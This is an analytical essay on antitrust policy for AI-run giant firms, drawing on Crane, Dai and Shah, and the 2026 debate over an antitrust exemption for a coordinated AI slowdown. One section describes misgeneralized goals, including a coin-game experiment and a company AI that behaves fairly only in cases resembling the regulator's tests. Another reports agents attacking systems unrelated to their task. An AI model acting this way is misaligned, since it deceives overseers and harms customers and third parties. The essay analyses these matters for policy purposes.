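Crane doubts that any of this can preserve competition in the long run and considers three responses to giant AI-run firms. Governments could keep mandating competition, simulate it inside the firm, or drop it as a goal and regulate the objectives of the firm's AI.

Crane expects existing competition law to last for a generation or more, because businesses take time to reorganise around a new technology, legal systems often outlive their original justification, and some customers will keep paying for goods and services provided by people. Merger control should last longest, because two firms cannot merge without applying to the authorities, whatever their AI can do. But a firm that can grow without limit does not need to merge. Crane thinks antitrust may eventually amount to little more than a ban on mergers among the few giant firms that remain.

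A regulator would simulate competition by making the company give each of its businesses a separate AI with a separate goal. The AI running the railway would try to maximise the railway's profit and ignore the shops, as if someone else owned them. A stricter version would divide a single business, such as groceries, into several units and make them compete. American law would have to change first, because it does not treat an agreement between parts of the same company as an agreement.

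Crane thinks this would disappoint. AI systems that learn to avoid competing with other firms could also avoid competing within one firm, and the same owner would keep the economic power. Prices might even rise. Suppose the company owns the only railway and the only grocery chain in a region. Bringing a crate of food to the shops costs the railway $20, the shops have no other costs, and customers buy 100 − P crates a day at a price of P dollars per crate.

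| | One AI sets the price | Railway and shops each maximise their own profit |
|---|---|---|
| Railway's charge to the shops | $20 (cost) | $60 |
| Price to customers | $60 | $80 |
| Crates sold a day | 40 | 20 |
| Total profit | $1,600 | $1,200 |

If the railway and the shops have separate goals, the railway adds a monopoly markup and the shops add another on top, so customers pay more and the company earns less. Economists call this double marginalisation. The same thing would happen after a real break-up that left a monopoly at each stage, so a court would do better to create several grocers than to separate one grocer from one railway.

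Crane considers the remaining response the most likely. A regulator would tell the company's AI to maximise the total benefit to society and divide it among customers, workers and owners by a set formula. Suppose patients would pay up to $1 billion for a new medicine that costs $100 million to make, leaving a surplus of $900 million. If the formula gives half to patients, 30% to owners and 20% to workers, patients pay $550 million in total and keep a benefit of $450 million. The company still has a reason to innovate because it earns more when it invents something more valuable. Under traditional monopoly regulation, a company's profit depends mainly on its costs, so it gains little from doing better.

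Someone has to estimate what patients would be willing to pay, and the company's own AI would have the best data. If it put the figure at $1.2 billion, the apparent surplus would be $1.1 billion, and patients would pay $650 million instead of $550 million while still appearing to get half the surplus. Crane accepts that regulators would need AI tools about as capable as the company's. Crane also suggests that a dominant firm might need clearance before deploying a new system, followed by continuous monitoring. That clearance would be consent in the strict sense, and it would cover a firm that had grown without acquisitions.

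### Can a regulator read an AI's objectives?

The proposal depends on an AI's intentions being easier to discover than a person's. Crane argues that antitrust law judges human managers by what they do because they hide their motives. An AI's workings are obscure, but in Crane's view its intentions are "perfectly clear" to anyone who can see its objective function, the mathematical statement of what it has to maximise. A regulator could therefore inspect and change the objective directly.

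Crane's own example, of pricing programs that learn by trial and error, counts against this. Programs that learned only from the prices they had charged tended to settle on monopoly prices, while those that also worked out what other prices would have earned tended to settle on competitive ones. Crane treats the method of learning as part of what the designer tells the program to do. But both kinds of program had the same objective, to maximise profit, so a regulator who read only that objective could not have told them apart. Crane acknowledges in a footnote that knowing the objective does not make an AI's outputs easy to predict.

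The difficulty is greater with the models that companies now use, because no single line of code contains the model's goal. Developers first train the model to predict text, then reward it for good results on many tasks, and then give it written instructions. A regulator can read the instructions and the rules for rewards, but the goal the model has actually learned may differ from both.

An experiment by Langosco and colleagues, published in 2022, shows how this happens. They trained an AI to play a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the right-hand end. The stated objective was clear and had not changed, but the AI had learned a different one that earned the same reward during training.

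Findings from 2026 suggest that developers have not solved this problem in far more capable systems. In *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported that training older Claude models on cases like those in a misbehaviour test improved their scores on the test but not in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas carried over much better and cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Developers can therefore sometimes instil the aims they want, but in December Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

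If the people who train a model cannot be sure what it aims at, neither can a regulator who reads the objective it was given. The example company's AI might divide the surplus correctly in every case that resembled the regulator's tests and favour the company elsewhere, without anyone at the company intending it. Prescribing an objective would still stop an owner from openly ordering the AI to exploit customers, and it would give a court something to enforce. But most of the protection would have to come from the monitoring that Crane mentions last, in which officials check prices, wages and quality, judging a firm by its conduct as competition authorities do now.

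### Regulating AI like a utility

Narechania and Sitaraman propose utility-style rules that include separation, equal access, price regulation, interoperability and a public alternative. These rules do not require officials to know an AI's goals.

Regulators would struggle to check whether a developer was giving equal access. The developer could charge every bank the same price but answer its own bank's requests faster, or give that bank a new model a few weeks early. Regulators would have to audit the service or wait for complaints, and a bank that depends on the developer may be afraid to complain. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore regard equal access without separation as second best.

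Another option is to control prices directly, which Crane thinks would work badly for a company whose many products share the same costs. Suppose the example company spends $9 billion a year on training and uses the model only for freight and banking. Freight takes two-thirds of the computing but brings in one-third of the revenue. If a regulator divides the training cost by computing, freight must cover $6 billion. If the regulator divides it by revenue, freight must cover $3 billion. For a railway that carries a billion tonnes a year, the permitted price differs by $3 a tonne, and neither method is obviously right. With hundreds of products, the regulator would have to make hundreds of such choices. Crane's objection is strong against setting the prices of everything a giant firm sells, but weaker if the firm sells only access to a model, as it would after a separation.

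Interoperability rules make it easier to change suppliers. American telephone companies must let customers keep their numbers when they switch, a rule that removed one of the main reasons for staying. For AI, Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a common technical interface, so that software written for one developer's model would also work with another's. This would help a grocer whose shops depend on the example company's AI, provided the grocer could also move its records and instructions to a rival system. The grocer's right to cancel the contract would then be more useful, though not by much if the rival systems were far worse.

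A government could also run its own cloud computing service, which would give developers an alternative if private providers raised their prices or favoured their own models. Corrigan compares this to the US Postal Service, which operates alongside FedEx and UPS. A public cloud would need many chips, which it would buy from the same few manufacturers as everyone else.

Rules set in advance also avoid some of the delay of lawsuits. An antitrust case binds only the firms in it, so the government has to sue each offender separately, and private companies may hesitate to sue a supplier they cannot do without. But a legislature has to pass the rules first, and it may not know enough to write good ones while a technology is new. Narechania and Sitaraman would still act early, before the industry is strong enough to resist. They argue that the industry's structure changes much more slowly than its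 products. They are more cautious where the evidence is thin, and would not yet separate chip making from cloud computing, because one firm may provide both better than two.

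## Whether governments would refuse consent

The power to block, license or break up a firm does nothing until officials use it. In July 2005 Walmart applied for federal deposit insurance for a small bank in Utah, which it said would process card payments from its shops. Local banks feared that it would later open branches in those shops. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation received more than 13,000 letters, held hearings, and in 2006 suspended decisions on all applications of this kind. Walmart gave up in March 2007, having been neither refused nor given the approval it needed.

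The example company could expect similar opposition from the banks, grocers and railways it wanted to replace. Such firms employ people in nearly every electoral district, and they can give an authority evidence that officials would struggle to collect alone. Voters may also dislike having one owner for the bank, the shops and the trains, regardless of its prices. But opposition can fade. Firms that rely on the company's AI may be afraid to complain, and Crane expects voters to stop supporting limits that deprive them of cheap goods and new medicines.

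A worldwide acquisition also needs clearance from several authorities. Suppose five must each clear it, and each has a 30% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The true figure would be lower, because authorities consult one another and hear the same arguments. The calculation also leaves out any business the company builds itself rather than buys.

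### Dai and Shah on competition between countries

Dai thought this kind of resistance would not last. Companies that grow too big today often become wasteful monopolies, and countries that tolerate them fall behind. Dai argued that this competition between countries had helped create the institutions that limit company size. If advanced AI made giant firms more efficient than small ones, the same competition would work against those institutions. Inertia might preserve them for a while, but countries that let one AI run the economy would outgrow the rest.

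Dai added that antitrust law must also come from people's fear of concentrated power, and that this fear would persist. Shah thought this fear was the main cause of antitrust law, and would have been "surprised but not shocked" to learn that competition between countries explained most of it. Dai replied that when the Soviet Union's planned economy seemed likely to overtake the West, many people in the West wanted to adopt central planning too. Dai admitted that this example also counts against predicting the future from theory, since the people who trusted the theory of central planning were wrong.

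Shah accepted that military rivalry would create such pressure, but asked what countries compete for when they are not preparing for war. An inefficient company goes bankrupt, while a country with slow growth keeps its territory and government. Voters might replace that government, but then governments compete to please voters, who may not want one firm to run everything.

Dai answered that countries ultimately compete for a say in the fate of the universe. Shah objected that this would affect policy only if governments thought through the long-term effects of AI, considered this particular argument, and trusted it enough to act. Shah added that nothing would correct the governments that didn't. Dai then gave more ordinary reasons to expect centralisation. Some countries already have authoritarian governments, others have weak antitrust laws, and leaders and voters everywhere want power and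 prestige. Dai wrote that "we might as well ignore" countries that resisted and fell far behind, because they would have so little influence.

This last step changes the question, because taking it means conceding that some governments might keep refusing indefinitely. Their refusal would matter a great deal to the people living under them, even if it had little effect on a forecast of who will control most of the world's resources.

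Shulman's 2010 paper on emulations, which Dai quoted, describes a much harsher contest between countries. An economy of software workers might double in size every few weeks, so a country that restricted them could quickly lose its economic and military position. Other countries might repeal their restrictions to avoid this. A country with a large enough lead could disarm the rest, and Shulman thought a society run by organisations of emulations might accept enormous casualties to achieve its aims.

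How long a country could keep refusing consent depends on how fast other countries grow. The table compares two countries whose economies start at the same size.

| Growth where the law limits giant firms | Growth where it does not | Period | Size of the second economy relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 3% a year | 10 years | 1.1 times |
| 10% a year | 20% a year | 10 years | 2.4 times |
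| Doubles every 8 weeks | Doubles every 4 weeks | 1 year | About 90 times |

In the first case, a government could keep its antitrust law for a generation and remain a serious power. In the last case, where growth is far faster than any economy has ever achieved, it would have only months to decide whether to keep that law.

### What evidence bears on the argument

Dai's argument depends partly on whether competition between countries has shaped antitrust law, and the historical record mostly supports Shah. Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890, when American industry was already overtaking Britain's, because farmers and small businesses were angry about trusts and railways. German courts enforced cartel agreements from 1897, and Germany still became an industrial power. Germany and Japan adopted modern antitrust laws after 1945 largely because the United States, which had defeated them,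 wanted them to.

The record also supports the one point Dai and Shah agreed on. In 1942 the Roosevelt administration decided to postpone antitrust cases that might interfere with war production.

In peacetime, the pressure has been weaker. In 2019 the French and German governments wanted Siemens and Alstom to merge their train businesses so that Europe could compete with a much larger Chinese manufacturer. The European Commission blocked the merger because it expected higher prices for trains and signals. In January 2025, however, the British government replaced the chairman of the Competition and Markets Authority with a former Amazon executive, as part of a campaign to make regulators do more for growth. These cases suggest that governments will loosen enforcement to keep up with other countries. They do not show a government accepting monopolies across whole industries, but no government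 has yet had evidence that such monopolies would bring much faster growth.

That is the other empirical step. It remains untested, and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, disputes it. The institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the idea of a race between the United States and China a "critical asset" for American AI firms, because it wins them government support. The institute also complains that the race makes any restraint on corporate power look unpatriotic, and argues that promoting national monopolies has not reliably made nations competitive. The companies' argument could be true even though they benefit from it, but a government that hears it from a firm seeking permission to merge should ask for evidence that this merger would help.

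Even companies that want AI development to slow down appeal to this rivalry. In the November essay that set out principles for legislation, Amodei wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The rivalry may also be partly negotiable, because the White House agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in the same essay.

### Regulatory lag and capture

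Officials who wanted to refuse consent might act too late. Raemon, another commenter on Dai's post, asked Shah why existing institutions should hold up in a world with advanced AI. Raemon roughly estimated, from years of reading the news, that the American government acts about ten years after a technology appears and that its first attempts are usually confused. Shah replied that the stakes were higher this time and that even the industry seemed to favour regulation.

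Shah asked whether Raemon imagined a government that spends ten years in confusion, orders a company to break up, and is then overthrown by it. Raemon expected something worse, arguing that regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it regulates, was already common and that one or several companies might have unprecedented power within two or three years. By the time officials had chosen a response, those companies might have captured them far more thoroughly, replaced them or made them irrelevant. Shah found this plausible but would have bet against it, and agreed to qualify the original claim that existing institutions would restrain companies.

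Some American antitrust cases take about ten years. The FTC sued over Facebook's purchase of Instagram more than eight years after the deal. Other authorities have moved much faster on AI. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT four months after its release, and China had rules for generative AI in force within nine months. Neither country needed a new statute to do this. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) expects AI to change beyond recognition in the years that Congress can take to act, but adds that governments are often right to be slow because their powers are so great.

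Government delay protects the public when a firm needs approval before it can act, as Walmart found, but helps the firm when the government can only enforce the law afterward. For the example company, delay is therefore mostly a problem where it grows by opening businesses or signing management contracts.

Capture is harder to measure, but AI companies do spend heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to oppose state AI laws, among other aims. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that favours more regulation. While the companies disagree, politicians can find money on either side, which gives them some protection against capture. That protection would weaken if one developer pulled far ahead of the others, which is also when the government would most need to act independently.

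Another commenter suggested that a company could avoid strong governments by setting up in a poor country with corrupt officials. Shah doubted that AI researchers would move there. The commenter replied that the company might not need them, because its AI could run automated mines and factories with a few people as figureheads. Shah accepted this, but noted that it would centralise only that country's economy.

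The company would also need chips, and probably foreign customers. The governments of richer countries could restrict its access to both and seize its assets within their borders. These measures would work best early on. Factories that could make their own chips and machines would be much harder to stop by cutting off supplies, and a country that hosted them might become a military power.

### Control of the American enforcers

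The Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on Rebecca Slaughter's dismissal lets the president remove FTC commissioners over policy. Supporters argue that voters should be able to hold someone responsible for what an agency does. A president elected to fight monopolies could now replace commissioners who were reluctant to sue, but a firm that wants leniency now has to persuade only the president.

One example comes from the Justice Department, which never had such independence. In January 2025 the department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from buying Juniper, a rival maker of networking equipment, for $14 billion. It settled in June, days before the trial, with HPE agreeing to sell a small business and license some of Juniper's AI software. Press reports said intelligence officials had favoured the merger because it would help American companies compete with China's Huawei.

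The department then dismissed two senior antitrust officials. One of them, Roger Alford, accused lobbyists of having influenced the settlement, which the department denied. Their superior, Gail Slater, lost her job in February 2026. The national security argument may have been sound, since Huawei is a strong competitor, but nobody had to prove it in court.

State attorneys general are harder for a president or a company to control, because most answer to their own voters. Several intervened in the court's review of the HPE settlement. They also sued over Nexstar's purchase of the broadcaster Tegna, which federal officials had allowed. In April 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Nexstar to keep Tegna separate while the case continued. But states also sued in June 2019 to stop T-Mobile from buying Sprint, continued after the Justice Department accepted the deal the next month, and lost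 in 2020. They have far fewer lawyers than the federal government, and Congress could limit their powers.

### Foreign vetoes

A foreign government may refuse consent to a deal that Washington allows. It can use merger control or investment screening, which lets it block foreign purchases it considers a threat to national security. In 2018 the American chip maker Qualcomm abandoned its $44 billion purchase of the Dutch company NXP because China had not approved it by the companies' deadline, although every other required authority had.

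China has since used investment screening against an AI deal. Manus, an AI agent start-up with Chinese founders, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it, reportedly for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry began a review in January 2026, and in April the Chinese authorities prohibited the purchase and told the companies to undo it. The move to Singapore did not prevent this, because Manus's founders and much of its technology came from China.

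Such vetoes would restrain the example company less than these cases suggest. It has no large sales in China, so it could buy an American railway without China's approval. A government with leverage may use it for purposes other than protecting competition, such as keeping technology at home, and may drop its objection in exchange for something else. Washington can also retaliate. In September 2025, after the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, President Trump threatened new tariffs. The Commission did not withdraw the fine, but officials deciding whether to block a favoured American company would now have to expect a trade dispute.

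### A coordinated slowdown

In 2026 the leading AI companies asked for permission to agree among themselves to develop AI more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work could not keep pace. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, but warned that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support.

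The legal obstacle to a joint pause by AI labs is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that when competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without hearing any justification, and a joint pause looks like such an agreement. A court that did hear the justification might still reject it. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let an engineers' association defend a ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition made buildings dangerous.

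Felstead takes an example from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies other developers, who stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. The risk is high if the companies sign a contract with each other to stop, and intermediate if each contracts separately with the same auditor. The features that would make a pause reliable, such as binding commitments and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

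Governments have reason to be suspicious of an agreement to pause training, because the companies can benefit from it whether or not it makes anyone safer. If four developers each spend $10 billion a year on training new models and agree to stop for six months, each postpones $5 billion of spending while customers keep paying for the existing models.

Members of Congress had drafted an antitrust exemption before Amodei's essay appeared. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026), proposed in June, would let companies share information about serious AI risks, and would let them coordinate a delay if they first notified the attorney general and the FTC in writing. In court, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only for safety. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks submitted a similar text in July that required notice only to the attorney general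 (Congressional Record, 2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

Under Latta's draft, companies could go ahead after giving notice, without waiting for an answer. But the exemption would not protect them if the attorney general or the FTC determined that they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. The president can dismiss the people who make that decision, so a slowdown could become illegal if White House policy changed. The draft also kept the notices secret, which would make it hard for outsiders to check what the companies had agreed. It expressly ruled out price-fixing and dividing up markets, but only in the part on sharing information. Only the requirement that safety be their sole aim would stop companies from using a delay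 for those purposes.

The Trump administration reacted with suspicion. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported a speech by FTC chair Ferguson two days before Gold's article. Ferguson objected to companies seeking regulation and an exemption together, because the regulation would keep out new competitors while the exemption let existing ones cooperate. He called this a personal opinion and noted that the president would set federal AI policy. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption.

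The charge of protecting incumbents is fair if new rules restrict start-ups more than leading developers. An antitrust exemption alone would give the leaders little protection from competition, because developers outside the agreement could catch up while its members waited.

Other critics agreed with Ferguson's conclusion for different reasons. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse but also proposed a way to organise safety talks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubted that the industry should police itself. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) describes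 a private lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of having already agreed to slow down, at the expense of paying subscribers. The companies' public support for a slowdown does not by itself prove an agreement, but the suit shows why their lawyers are nervous.

The EU's competition chief said that competition reduces the risks of AI, and also raised the need to regulate AI companies, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Competition could help if customers left developers whose systems misbehaved, but it helps less when the victims are not customers, as in a cyberattack on a hospital. At the same event, a senior American official was more open than Ferguson to the proposed safety work, and wanted to hear more about it before deciding whether it was a problem.

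These refusals are some evidence for Shah's view that governments resist concentrated power. They are weaker evidence about the example company, because officials can refuse an exemption without taking any action but would have to act to stop a company's growth. The administration also wanted AI to advance quickly, so competition policy and rivalry with China both gave it reasons to refuse. Dai's argument is about cases where those two aims conflict.

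Much safety cooperation may not need an exemption. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists forms of cooperation that restrict output much less than a pause, including testing one another's models and reporting accidents. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 under existing law. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller) also argues that companies have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. But Felstead thinks even unfounded fears of antitrust liability can discourage useful work, because private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can sue regardless of what federal officials promise.

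Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. The Justice Department and the FTC give opinions on proposed conduct when companies ask. One expert urged them to answer promptly but warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that harm competition. Another objected to letting antitrust officials weigh safety against competition, arguing that they have no expertise in safety and might then be asked to weigh other social goals too. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2024 and began considering new ones in February 2026.

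Felstead also opposes a general exemption and would prefer Congress to require developers to stop when a model crosses a defined danger threshold. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so this would largely remove the antitrust problem. Congress would have to define the threshold, and in June Felstead saw no sign that it was about to do so.
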